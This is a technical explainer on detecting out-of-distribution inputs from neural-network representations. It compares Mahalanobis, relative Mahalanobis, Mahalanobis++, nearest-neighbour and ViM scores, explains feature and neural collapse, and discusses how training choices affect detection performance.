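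When features are correlated, a covariance matrix replaces the separate standard deviations. Lee and colleagues store a mean vector μ_c for each class and one covariance matrix S that all classes share:

S = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i − μ_{y_i})(h_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ

Here y_i is the class of reference input i. The squared distance of a new input to class c, and its score, are

M_c(x) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

M(x) = min_c M_c(x)

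The formula assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape and orientation. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that if the classes form such clouds, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. However, a softmax head can also fit classes with other shapes, so using one doesn't imply that the classes are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues also found that choosing the class with the smallest M_c was about as accurate as using the softmax head. This is evidence that the class means are well placed, but only weak evidence about the edges of the clouds, which determine where a 95% threshold falls. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) later ran a normality test on their own embeddings, and it rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class.

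Computing S⁻¹ can also be a problem. *Igeood* (2022) notes that the covariance matrix often lacks full rank, meaning that the reference data do not vary at all in some directions, so software uses a pseudo-inverse instead. A pseudo-inverse gives those directions zero weight, so moving an input along one of them does not change its distance, even though the reference data never vary that way.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

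Mahalanobis distance can miss inputs that resemble the reference data because it adds up contributions from every direction. Let λ_d be the variance of the reference data along the d-th principal direction of S, and l_d the input's displacement from the class mean along it. Then

M_c(x) = Σ_d l_d² / λ_d

For ordinary Gaussian data, each term in the squared distance averages 1. With 768 features, the squared distance to an input's own class averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. If an unfamiliar image is displaced by three standard deviations in a single direction, the displacement adds only 9 to the total, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

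Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The OOD images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance and looked much like the reference data in the rest. The AUROC was 0.75. Ren and colleagues' solution is to fit one more Gaussian, with mean μ_0 and covariance S_0, to all the reference data regardless of class, and subtract the distance to it:

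R(x) = min_c [M_c(x) − M_0(x)]

M_0(x) = (h − μ_0)ᵀ S_0⁻¹ (h − μ_0)

In a direction where all the class means coincide, the class Gaussian and the global Gaussian are the same, so their contributions cancel. Removing these contributions raised the AUROC to 0.81. The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones in the same directions that separate the known classes.

That assumption can make the relative distance R insensitive to some shifts. S_0 equals S plus the covariance of the class means, and C means can differ in at most C − 1 independent directions. With ten classes and 768 features, R therefore depends on only nine directions, the same number as softmax. If a new scanner shifted h only along the other 759, plain Mahalanobis distance would increase but R would not. With 1,000 classes, R may depend on all 768 directions.

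Relative distance helped most when the model had not been fine-tuned. On CLINC, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, Ren and colleagues used it to raise the AUROC of a pre-trained BERT language model from 0.75 to 0.92. With CLIP on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.82. But with a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, plain distance reached 0.94 and relative distance 0.93. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning already removes most of the features that do not separate the classes, which leaves few for relative distance to cancel.

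Later work confirms that plain Mahalanobis distance is weak on OOD data close to the reference data. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.69 for a ResNet-18 on such data, and 0.80 after adjusting the covariance. Sometimes the low-variance directions are the most useful. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recomputed the distance using only part of the spectrum. One ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, detected OOD images best when they kept mainly the low-variance directions, so dropping those directions would have made detection worse.

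### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun and colleagues avoid fitting a shape to the data. They scale every reference representation to length 1 and store all of them. For a new input, they scale h in the same way, compute its Euclidean distance to every stored vector and sort the distances. The score is the k-th smallest:

r_k(x) = ‖h/‖h‖ − u_(k)‖

where u_(k) is the k-th nearest stored vector. Neither the score nor the threshold uses class labels.

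The score r_k gives an estimate of the density of the reference data near the input. If n stored vectors lie on the unit sphere in m dimensions, this density is approximately k / (c n r_k^(m−1)), where c is a constant, so a larger distance means a lower density. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r_k gives the same decisions as Bayes' rule applied to the estimated density. The proof assumes that OOD inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense part of the reference data. In practice, a hospital's unfamiliar images are more likely to come from a few sources, such as a new scanner, and to cluster in a few regions of the space.

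Nearest-neighbour distance assumes no particular shape for the reference distribution, but it does assume that Euclidean distance between normalised vectors is meaningful. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, it does not adjust for how much the reference data varies in each direction.

Sun and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour distance with Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using four OOD datasets. The average FPR@95 was 54.7% for nearest-neighbour distance, 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance and 67.0% for MSP. Results varied widely between datasets. The FPR@95 for nearest-neighbour distance was only 10.9% on texture photographs but 78.2% on Places, a set of scene images, compared with 74.0% for MSP on Places.

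Normalisation could explain part of the nearest-neighbour method's advantage over Mahalanobis distance, since only the nearest-neighbour method used vectors of length 1. But it also did better when both methods normalised their features. Sun and colleagues retrained the network with supervised contrastive learning, which gives images of the same class similar representations, and compared nearest neighbours with SSD+, a Mahalanobis method for contrastively trained networks. The average FPR@95 was 38.5% for nearest neighbours and 63.2% for SSD+.

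### ViM and the distance outside the main subspace

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes that representations of familiar inputs lie close to a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than h. An input whose representation lies far from this subspace is suspicious, whatever class it resembles.

To find the subspace, Wang and colleagues first move the origin to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the head's weights. This removes the bias from the formula for the logits. They then compute the eigenvectors of HᵀH, where each row of H is one reference representation measured from o. The eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues span the main subspace, and the remaining ones form the columns of a matrix Q. The part of h outside the subspace, called the residual, has length

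r(x) = ‖QQᵀ(h − o)‖

The residual can be a score in its own right, but Wang and colleagues found it weaker on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. They attribute this to its lack of class information, which matters when unfamiliar images differ only subtly from familiar ones. ViM therefore turns the residual into the logit of an imaginary extra class and computes that class's softmax probability:

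ViM(x) = exp(αr(x)) / (exp(αr(x)) + Σ_k exp(z_k))

The constant α is the average maximum logit of the reference data divided by their average residual, which puts the extra logit on the same scale as the others. Suppose these averages are 12 and 6, so α is 2. An image with an average residual and one dominant logit of 12 gets a score of 0.5. If its residual rises to 9 and the other logits stay the same, the extra logit rises to 18 and the score to 0.998.

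ViM ranks inputs in the same order as αr(x) + E, where E is the energy at T = 1. The residual r(x) measures movement in representation space that the logits may not reflect. On BiT, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.909 over four OOD datasets, compared with 0.866 for the best alternative. But adding the residual does not always help. In later tests on a SwinV2-B image model, ViM accepted 50.4% of the images in NINCO, a collection checked to contain no ImageNet classes, while energy alone accepted 38.3%.

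### Why vector length distorts the distance

Müller and Hein (2025) ran those tests in *Mahalanobis++* to explain why Mahalanobis distance works well on some models and badly on others. Mahalanobis distance accepted 58.2% of NINCO images with SwinV2-B but only 31.3% with a ViT-B/16 that was less accurate on ImageNet. They trace much of the difference to the lengths of the representations.

The same change of direction moves the tip of a long vector farther than the tip of a short one. Suppose the vectors for ordinary images of a class point up to 0.1 radians away from the class's main direction, and the vector for an unfamiliar image points 0.3 radians away. If the unfamiliar image's vector has length 10, its tip lies about 3 units from the line along the main direction. The tip of an ordinary image's vector with length 40 can lie about 4 units from that line. Measured by this distance, the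 ordinary image looks more unusual, although the unfamiliar image's angle is three times as large.

In SwinV2-B, longer feature vectors had larger Mahalanobis distances whether or not the image was OOD, so the detector accepted many unfamiliar images with short vectors. This would rarely matter in high-dimensional Gaussian data, where vectors in the same class have nearly the same length, but SwinV2-B's vector lengths varied far more than the fitted Gaussians predicted, both within and between classes. Müller and Hein use the effect of length to explain why Mahalanobis distance is oddly weak at detecting simple synthetic images. A plain black picture, for example, often activates the network weakly and produces a short vector.

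Their correction, Mahalanobis++, scales each representation to length 1:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

The developer computes the class means and shared covariance from the normalised vectors, then normalises each new input's vector and applies the usual formula. On SwinV2-B, normalising reduced the mismatch between each class's variance and the shared variance, as scored by one measure, from 0.26 to 0.12.

Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet models on five OOD datasets, including NINCO. They also report NINCO separately because most of the other four contain some images of ImageNet classes. The table gives the average FPR@95 across the models.

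| Score | Five datasets | NINCO only |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 61.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 54.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% | 43.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% |

Normalisation improved plain Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions were ViTs trained with the augreg recipe, and their vector lengths were already close to those expected under a Gaussian. For the larger of these two, normalisation raised FPR@95 from 21.0% to 23.9%. On 17 synthetic image tests, where failure meant accepting at least 10% of the images, plain Mahalanobis distance failed 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP-based ViT. Mahalanobis++ passed all 17 with both models.

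Nearest-neighbour distance, which also uses normalised vectors, did worse than Mahalanobis++ on all 44 models. This suggests that adjusting for variance helps once the vectors have equal length. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found a large lead for nearest neighbours. The two papers disagree even on the same architecture, ViT-B/16. Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance accepted 48.4% of images from SUN, a set of scenes, while plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 80.5%. Müller and Hein, using an augreg ViT-B/16, measured 54.3% for nearest neighbours and 25.7% for plain Mahalanobis distance over their five datasets. How a model is trained can therefore matter more than which of these scores is used.

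Some models may do better with some or all of the length kept. Janiak and colleagues divide h by ‖h‖^β, so β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 10 and 40 become 3.2 and 6.3, which reduces the ratio between them from 4 to 2. The best β varied with the model and dataset. They choose it from the geometry of the reference data alone, and this usually beat both β = 0 and β = 1.

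### The three-dimensional example again

The earlier example with three coordinates shows what each of these changes to Mahalanobis distance makes the detector ignore. Class A is centred on (4, 0, 0) and class B on (0, 4, 0), the standard deviation is 0.5 on every axis, and the first two coordinates are the logits. Each threshold accepts 95% of the reference data.

| Input | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | ViM |
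|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 6) | flags | misses | flags | flags |
| (12, 0, 0) | flags | flags | misses | misses |
| (7, 3, 0) | flags | misses | flags | misses |
| (2, 2, 0) | flags | flags | flags | misses |

Plain Mahalanobis distance detects all four inputs because the example's reference data are exactly Gaussian with a shared covariance, as the method assumes.

The relative distance depends only on an input's position along the direction of the line through the two class centres. The moves from the centre of class A to (4, 0, 6) and (7, 3, 0) are at right angles to that line, so both inputs get the same relative distance as that centre.

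Normalisation turns (12, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0), and it turns the centre of class A into the same vector. Mahalanobis++ therefore cannot detect an input that differs only in length, and neither can nearest neighbours on normalised vectors.

ViM's main subspace here is the plane of the two logits, so the residual is the absolute value of the third coordinate. Three of the inputs have a residual of zero. Energy alone would flag (2, 2, 0) because its logits are low, but ViM misses it. The constant α is about 10, so ordinary variation in the third coordinate changes the score more than this drop in the logits.

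### Choosing the layer, pooling and reference

Lee and colleagues originally measured distance at several layers, using each layer's own class means and covariance. Early layers preserve details, such as texture, that later ones may discard. In their test with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, combining the layers raised the share of OOD images caught from 54.5% to 91.5%. Using only the last layer but nudging each input towards its nearest class raised it to 92.3%.

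Combining layers requires a weight for each one. Lee and colleagues fit the weights by logistic regression on familiar and unfamiliar examples. *Why Should we Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2019) points out that this method shares a difficulty with ODIN because both require samples of the OOD data. Lee and colleagues say they could also tune the method without OOD samples and keep its performance. According to Müller and Hein, researchers have since switched to using only the layer just before the head.

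An early convolutional layer also produces too many numbers to use directly. An 8 × 8 grid with 256 channels has 16,384 activations, and their covariance matrix would have 268 million entries. Lee and colleagues average each channel over the grid, which leaves 256 numbers and a covariance matrix with 65,536 entries. But averaging dilutes local changes, because an unusual activation at one of the 64 positions contributes only a sixty-fourth of its value to the average.

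In contrastively trained networks, the developer can measure distance in either the layer before the head or a smaller "projection" layer that exists only for training. Sun and colleagues got better results from the layer before the head on every OOD dataset they tested. They suggest that its 2,048 features preserve more information than the projection's 128.

The amount of reference data limits how detailed the summary can be. A covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct entries. If a hospital has 200 pneumonia images, a covariance matrix fitted to that class would have no variance in at least 569 directions, so it could not be inverted. Sharing one matrix across classes uses all the reference data, but the matrix then describes no class exactly. A single global Gaussian, which Janiak and colleagues include as "marginal" Mahalanobis distance, needs no labels, but points between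 two classes can then count as normal. In the three-dimensional example, the global mean is (2, 2, 0), so the global distance there is zero even though no reference data are nearby.

For nearest neighbours, k plays a similar role. With k = 1, a single mislabelled or corrupted reference image makes its surroundings look normal. But if k exceeds the number of images in a rare class, the k-th neighbour of even a typical image of that class belongs to another class, so the image may trigger a false alarm. Sun and colleagues chose k by validation and used 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The best k depends on the size of the reference set. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet images, it fell from 1,000 to 10, the same fraction of the stored data. Averaging the distances to all k neighbours worked about as well as using only the k-th.

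### Memory and time

The nearest-neighbour method needs the most memory. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and storing 2,048 features for each at four bytes per number takes about 10.5 GB. Mahalanobis distance needs only 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix, which take about 25 MB. The relative version adds a second covariance matrix and needs about 42 MB.

Subsampling removes most of the difference. With 1% of the images, nearest neighbours needs about 105 MB. Sun and colleagues found that this barely changed accuracy, with an average FPR@95 of 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full set.

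Sun and colleagues also timed the scores on a ResNet-50. MSP took 7.0 milliseconds per image, nearest neighbours 10.3 with the full reference set and 7.0 with 1% of it, and Mahalanobis distance 35.8. Mahalanobis distance can be computed faster. Evaluating the full matrix formula separately for 1,000 classes takes about 4.2 billion multiplications. If the developer instead uses the covariance to rescale the class means in advance and each new input once, only 1,000 ordinary Euclidean distances remain to be computed, and the total falls to about 6 million. ViM also adds little computation, and Wang and colleagues compare its overhead to that of the head itself.

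### Scoring against the pretraining density

All these detectors need reference data, but users of a foundation model often have no access to its pretraining data. *LevyScore* (2025) proposes measuring how far a representation deviates from the pretraining density without any of that data. It applies to joint-embedding models, which learn similar representations for related views of the same input, such as two crops of one photograph. The method relies on the principle that such training produces Gaussian embeddings.

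If the density of a model's representations is known in advance, it can replace stored examples. Suppose that the model's 768 features followed independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 95% of representations would then have lengths between 26.3 and 29.1, so a user could tell that a vector of length 40 was highly unusual without seeing any pretraining images. But if training had not produced that distribution, the range would be wrong, and the user could not easily detect the error without reference data.

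*LevyScore* reports state-of-the-art results on a task closer to failure prediction than to OOD detection. Discarding the lowest-confidence inputs improved accuracy on the rest, across several datasets and several classifiers trained on the frozen representations. The score compares inputs with the pretraining data, so it does not replace a local reference set.

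## How training decides what the representation can reveal

A distance in representation space can reveal only differences that the network still encodes. Training a classifier does little to preserve differences that don't help to separate its classes, and often removes them. In an extreme case from the three-dimensional example, the network mapped a new class exactly onto the centre of class A.

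### Feature collapse

Cross-entropy loss falls as the correct logit rises above the others, so a network can classify two pneumonia images that differ only in brightness correctly by giving them the same representation. A network that has learned to ignore brightness may also ignore it in images from a new scanner that are far brighter than any in the training data. It would then map these unfamiliar images onto the representations of familiar ones, which is called feature collapse.

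Collapse can be partial. Suppose that one coordinate of h equals the image's brightness multiplied by a small number ε, plus unrelated variation with a standard deviation of τ. Brightness has a standard deviation of 1 in the reference data, and the new scanner raises it by 6. Measured in standard deviations of the coordinate, the shift is

6ε / √(ε² + τ²)

If τ is 0.5, the shift is 5.4 standard deviations when ε is 1, 1.2 when ε is 0.1 and 0.12 when ε is 0.01. But if τ is zero, the shift is 6 standard deviations for any ε above zero, because Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread, which cancels the shrinkage. Euclidean distance to the nearest neighbours doesn't make this correction. A faint trace of the scanner can therefore still be useful in a direction where little else varies, unless ε is zero and no trace remains.

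### Roads and cats

An experiment with photographs suggests that networks keep some changes and discard others. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, used two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. They averaged the representations of 100 reference images and scaled the average to sum to 1, which gave a typical activation pattern Q. They scaled each test image's representation in the same way to get P, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

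D = Σ_k P_k log(P_k / (Q_k + 10⁻⁸))

D is close to zero when an image activates the features in the same proportions as the reference average, and it grows as the proportions diverge.

Turkish street scenes consistently diverged more from the average of Indian street scenes than did Indian images left out of that average. But standing cats diverged from a sleeping-cat reference about as much as other sleeping cats did. Both networks showed this pattern.

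Ponde and colleagues suggest a possible explanation. Training on ImageNet's labels does not require a network to separate cats by pose. The streets, however, differ in vegetation, vehicles and road markings, which may affect features the network learned for other purposes. Ignoring pose helps a network recognise cats, but it also keeps a detector from noticing changes in pose. If an animal shelter's camera began to record only standing cats, a detector based on this score would raise no alarm. A hospital could have the same problem if its classifier had learned to ignore whether patients were standing or lying down.

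The evidence is limited to small samples and one measure of shift. The photographs came from public Kaggle collections, so differences in cameras or image processing could have contributed to the gap between the countries. The divergence ignores the length of h and the correlations between features, so the representations might still contain pose in a form it can't detect. Training a classifier to predict pose from h would test that directly.

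Networks sometimes assign unfamiliar images of the same kind to many unrelated labels. This happened with two other kinds of image that Ponde and colleagues tested, microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art form. Neither is an ImageNet class. Images of each differed much more from their own average pattern than images of cats, dogs or cars did from theirs.

### Neural collapse

In well-trained classifiers, the last-layer representations of the training data approach a regular arrangement called neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Representations of the same class converge on their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equal in length and as far apart in angle as possible, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two of the C means. The head's weight vectors line up with these means, and the model comes to predict the class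 with the nearest mean. The means form an equilateral triangle when there are three classes and are almost at right angles to one another when there are 1,000.

Neural collapse concerns familiar data and feature collapse concerns unfamiliar inputs, and neither implies the other. If neural collapse were complete, every reference example in a class would have the same representation, the class mean. An unfamiliar input would then be easy to detect unless its representation fell exactly on a class mean, which would make it impossible to detect.

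Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment by Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, who controlled the degree of neural collapse during training. Stronger collapse helped OOD detection but made the features generalise less well to new data. They also cite evidence that collapse often occurs on the training set but not on the test set. Collapsed training features vary less than the features of ordinary new images, which makes it more important to set a distance threshold using images that were not used to compute the summary.

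### Networks that preserve distances

In 2020 and 2021, researchers proposed three methods, DUQ, SNGP and DDU, that try to prevent feature collapse during training. They aim to keep distances between representations roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

The lower bound prevents different inputs from sharing a representation, and the upper bound prevents a tiny change to an input from moving its representation far.

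DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) replaces the softmax head with a learned centre for each class and scores an input by its similarity to the nearest centre. An input far from every centre counts as unfamiliar. A penalty during training discourages collapse by keeping the gradient of the similarities with respect to the input near a fixed size.

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) instead limits the weights of residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If a change in x changes g(x) by at most c times as much, and c is below 1, the triangle inequality gives

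(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

SNGP's head is an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) uses similar limits on the weights but keeps the softmax head. After training, the developer fits a Gaussian to each class's representations. Low density under these Gaussians indicates an unfamiliar input, and high softmax entropy indicates one ambiguous between known classes.

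The guarantee weakens with depth because the bounds multiply. With c = 0.5 and ten blocks, distances could shrink to about a thousandth of their original size or grow 58-fold. If c is 1 or more, there is no lower bound. Distance between raw images is also a poor measure of how much they differ in meaning, since moving an X-ray sideways by a few pixels can change its pixel values more than adding a small tumour.

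Postels and colleagues later tested this family of methods in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021). They found that the methods detected OOD inputs well and could be extended to image segmentation, but gave poorly calibrated uncertainty estimates under distribution shift. All three methods also require control over training, so someone using a frozen foundation model can only choose among existing models and scores.

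### How pretraining and fine-tuning change the result

Janiak and colleagues tested 22 publicly available vision transformers to measure how much the choice of model matters. The ViT and DeiT3 models learned from labelled images, and the CLIP models learned from images with captions before fine-tuning. BEiT v2, MAE and EVA-02 learned first by reconstructing hidden parts of images, and DINOv2 learned without labels by matching different views of an image. They used ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the reference data and its validation images as the normal test inputs. The five OOD datasets were NINCO, iNaturalist, texture photographs, OpenImages-O and SSB-Hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's.

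The table compares differently trained versions of two base-size models. Averaged over the five datasets, plain Mahalanobis distance had an FPR@95 of 25.3% on the best model and 56.5% on the worst. The FPR@95 of relative Mahalanobis distance varied less, from 26.9% to 45.0%.

| Model | Labelled training data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet | 45.7% | 45.0% |
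| ViT | ImageNet-21k | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| ViT | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| EVA-02 | none | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| EVA-02 | ImageNet-21k | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| EVA-02 | ImageNet | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| EVA-02 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 40.8% | 40.3% |

Plain distance was weakest on the models without ImageNet fine-tuning, and relative distance helped these models most, as Ren and colleagues had found with BERT and CLIP.

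Fine-tuning on ImageNet improved detection with plain distance for both ImageNet-21k models but worsened detection with relative distance for EVA-02. More labelled pretraining lowered the FPR@95 of plain distance from 45.7% to 35.7% for the ViT but raised it from 37.6% to 40.8% for EVA-02. On DINOv2, which was not fine-tuned on ImageNet, plain distance had a lower FPR@95 (33.8%) than relative distance (41.4%).

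Pretraining also affects how unfamiliar the test images are. SSB-Hard takes its images from ImageNet-21k, so a model trained on ImageNet-21k may already have learned classes that count as OOD in the test. But SSB-Hard was the hardest dataset for every model. Plain distance on DINOv2 accepted 77.3% of SSB-Hard images as in-distribution, but only 1.4% of iNaturalist images.

ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of FPR@95. The ViT trained on both datasets was 78.5% accurate and had an FPR@95 of 35.7%, while a BEiT v2 model was 85.5% accurate and had an FPR@95 of 40.2%. Output scores were just as sensitive to training. On a BEiT v2 model fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, the maximum logit had an FPR@95 of 25.8%, better than the 43.6% for plain Mahalanobis distance. On a large DeiT3 model, the maximum logit did worse than plain distance, at 65.9% compared with 36.6%.

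### Geometry that predicts success

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the reference data that could predict these results without any OOD images. Two of them, local dimension and the within-class spectral slope, worked best together.

Local dimension, m, measures how many directions the data vary in around a typical point. If r_j is the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that point is

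m = −1 / [(1/k) Σ_{j=1..k} log(r_j / r_k)]

Janiak and colleagues use k = 50 neighbours and average over the dataset. In a smaller example with three neighbours, distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a dimension of 1.4, while distances of 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give about 16. Nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension because, in a high-dimensional space, most of the volume of a ball around a point lies near its surface.

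The within-class spectral slope, s, describes how unevenly variation within classes is spread across directions. It is the slope of a line fitted to the log eigenvalues of the shared covariance matrix S, sorted from largest to smallest. A slope of −0.01 over 768 features would mean that the largest variance is about 2,100 times the smallest. With a steeper slope, more of the variation among images of the same class lies along a few directions.

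Models with a lower product m|s|, where m is the local dimension and s is the slope, tended to have a lower FPR@95 with plain, relative and marginal Mahalanobis distance. A model with twice the local dimension needs a slope half as steep to reach the same product.

To explain the link, Janiak and colleagues split the squared Mahalanobis distance into two factors:

M = ‖h − μ‖² × Σ_i (p_i / λ_i)

Here λ_i is the variance along direction i, and p_i is the share of the squared displacement along it. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, both inputs lay at Euclidean distance 3, so the first factor was 9 for each. The second was 1/9 for the input on the wide axis and 4 for the other, which gave squared Mahalanobis distances of 1 and 36. When the λ_i differ greatly, ordinary images can therefore have very different scores depending on the direction of their displacement.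 The 95% threshold must then be high, so more OOD images fall below it. A large average gap between familiar and unfamiliar images therefore doesn't guarantee good detection. One BEiT v2 model had a larger gap than another along many directions but detected OOD images no better.

The prediction is less certain than the algebra. Janiak and colleagues compared about a dozen kinds of geometric measure, several of them on three different matrices, using only about 20 models from a few related families, so some combination could fit these models well by chance. They also fitted a formula, with separate coefficients for each model, to predict how the spread of scores changes as vector lengths are rescaled. Its median rank correlation with the measured spread was 0.54, with an interquartile range of 0.67, so at least a quarter of the models must have had a correlation of 0.33 or less.

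### Adjusting vector length

Janiak and colleagues use the same geometry to choose β, the exponent that controls how strongly they normalise the representations. They try values between −2 and 2 and calculate m|s| for each on the reference data. They choose the interior value of β where m|s| is furthest from the average of its two endpoint values.

For most models the curve has a peak, so the rule picks a high value of m|s|, even though a low value predicted success in the comparison between models. For some ViTs the curve has a trough, and the rule picks that instead. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern between models does not necessarily identify the best β within one model, so the rule is empirical.

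Across 21 models, the rule gave an average FPR@95 of 37.2%, compared with 40.4% for plain Mahalanobis distance and 37.6% for Mahalanobis++, which uses full normalisation and gets most of the benefit with less work. The rule beat both on ten models, tied with the better of the two on four and did worse than the better one on seven. The largest gain was on the EVA-02 model without labelled training, where FPR@95 fell from 44.6% with Mahalanobis++ to 40.6% with the rule. On a large EVA-02 model, FPR@95 rose from 37.0% with no normalisation to 40.2% with the rule. For relative distance, the rule gave 37.3% and full normalisation gave 37.5%.

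### Which scores win for small and large shifts

Janiak and colleagues' models differ in several ways, so their comparison cannot isolate the effects of most of those differences. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the factors more systematically. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained ViT on each of four small-image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. They also varied the training loss and whether they used dropout, and repeated each combination with five random seeds. They compared 22 scores on each model.

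Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier grouped the OOD datasets into near, middle and far by representing all the images with CLIP, measuring four kinds of distance from the training data and clustering the results. Their main performance measure, AUGRC, is the share of inputs that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower values are better. The OOD comparison counts OOD inputs as wrong and excludes familiar images that the model misclassified. They tested the detection of those misclassifications separately.

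They then ranked the scores in each setting and tested every pair for a significant difference. Scores that did not differ significantly from one another formed a group, and every score in a group with the best-ranked score was a winner. For example, if A ranks first and differs significantly from C but not from B, then A and B win and C does not, even if B and C do not differ significantly. This avoids declaring a single winner when the differences could be noise. They did not adjust the pairwise tests for the number of comparisons, so the evidence for including a score among the winners is firmer than the evidence for excluding one.

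Several of the winning scores combine the head with the representation:

- **CTM** is the largest cosine between h and any class's weight vector.
- **fDBD** measures how far h is from the boundaries between classes, relative to its distance from the mean of the training features.
- **NNGuide** multiplies negative energy by a measure of similarity to nearby training examples.
- **pNML** measures how easily the head could be refitted to give the input a different label.
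- **Reconstruction error** is the part of h that remains outside the main subspace of the training data, much like ViM's residual. Kernel PCA allows that subspace to be curved.

| Task | VGG-13 trained from scratch | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | MSP, GEN, learned confidence | MSP, GEN |
| Near OOD | energy, maximum logit, often NNGuide | no consistent winner |
| Middle OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel PCA reconstruction error |
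| Far OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

Softmax scores were best at detecting errors on familiar images for both networks. On VGG-13, logit scores were best for small shifts, and scores that use the direction or position of h performed better as the shift grew. On the ViT, scores that measure what lies outside the main subspace were among the best at every level of shift.

Neural collapse is a possible explanation. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how closely the weight vectors matched the class means. Their results correspond to an overall cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 for VGG-13 but only 0.37 to 0.57 for the ViT. If collapse is complete, every familiar image has h equal to a class mean and parallel to a weight vector, so its CTM score is 1. An unfamiliar image whose h points between the means scores lower. The ViT's weight vectors don't indicate well where familiar images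 lie, which weakens this comparison.

The two networks differ in both architecture and pretraining, so the results don't show which difference matters. The same paper cites a study by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger that better isolates the effect of training. They compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models that shared an architecture and training dataset but used different training recipes. No detector was best for all the recipes.

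In another experiment, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier removed the low-variance directions from the representations before scoring. On VGG-13, this improved detection with Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons, but it would have made detection worse on Janiak and colleagues' ImageNet-21k ViT.

### Predicting the right detector

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested whether neural-collapse measurements could select a detector for a new model without OOD data. They fitted a predictor to the VGG-13 results and used it to shortlist about eight scores for each ResNet-18. The AUGRC gap between the best shortlisted score and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for CTM, the strongest single score.

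This comparison favours the shortlist, because a list of eight scores is more likely than a single score to include a good detector. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, which are a fairer baseline, the predictor reduced the gap by 36% for near and middle shifts and by 65% for far shifts. A user would still have to choose one score from the list. The method also failed to transfer to fine-tuned ViTs and to 47 ImageNet models, where it did about as well as random shortlists.

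### What to check on reference data

Because geometry predicts success only roughly, users should test each distance score on their own model and data. The first check is the false-alarm rate on new but ordinary inputs. The hospital can fit the class means and covariance to one set of X-rays, set the threshold on a second and count false alarms on a third. About 5% of the third set should exceed the threshold. If the rate is much higher for one class or scanner, the reference data represent that group poorly. The hospital can also compare distances for the model's own training images with those for new images from the same source to check whether the training features have collapsed.

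The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix show how many directions have almost no variation. In those directions, a small estimation error can dominate the distance. If vector length correlates strongly with distance, normalisation is worth trying. The product m|s| may help compare closely related models, but no published cut-off separates safe values from unsafe ones.

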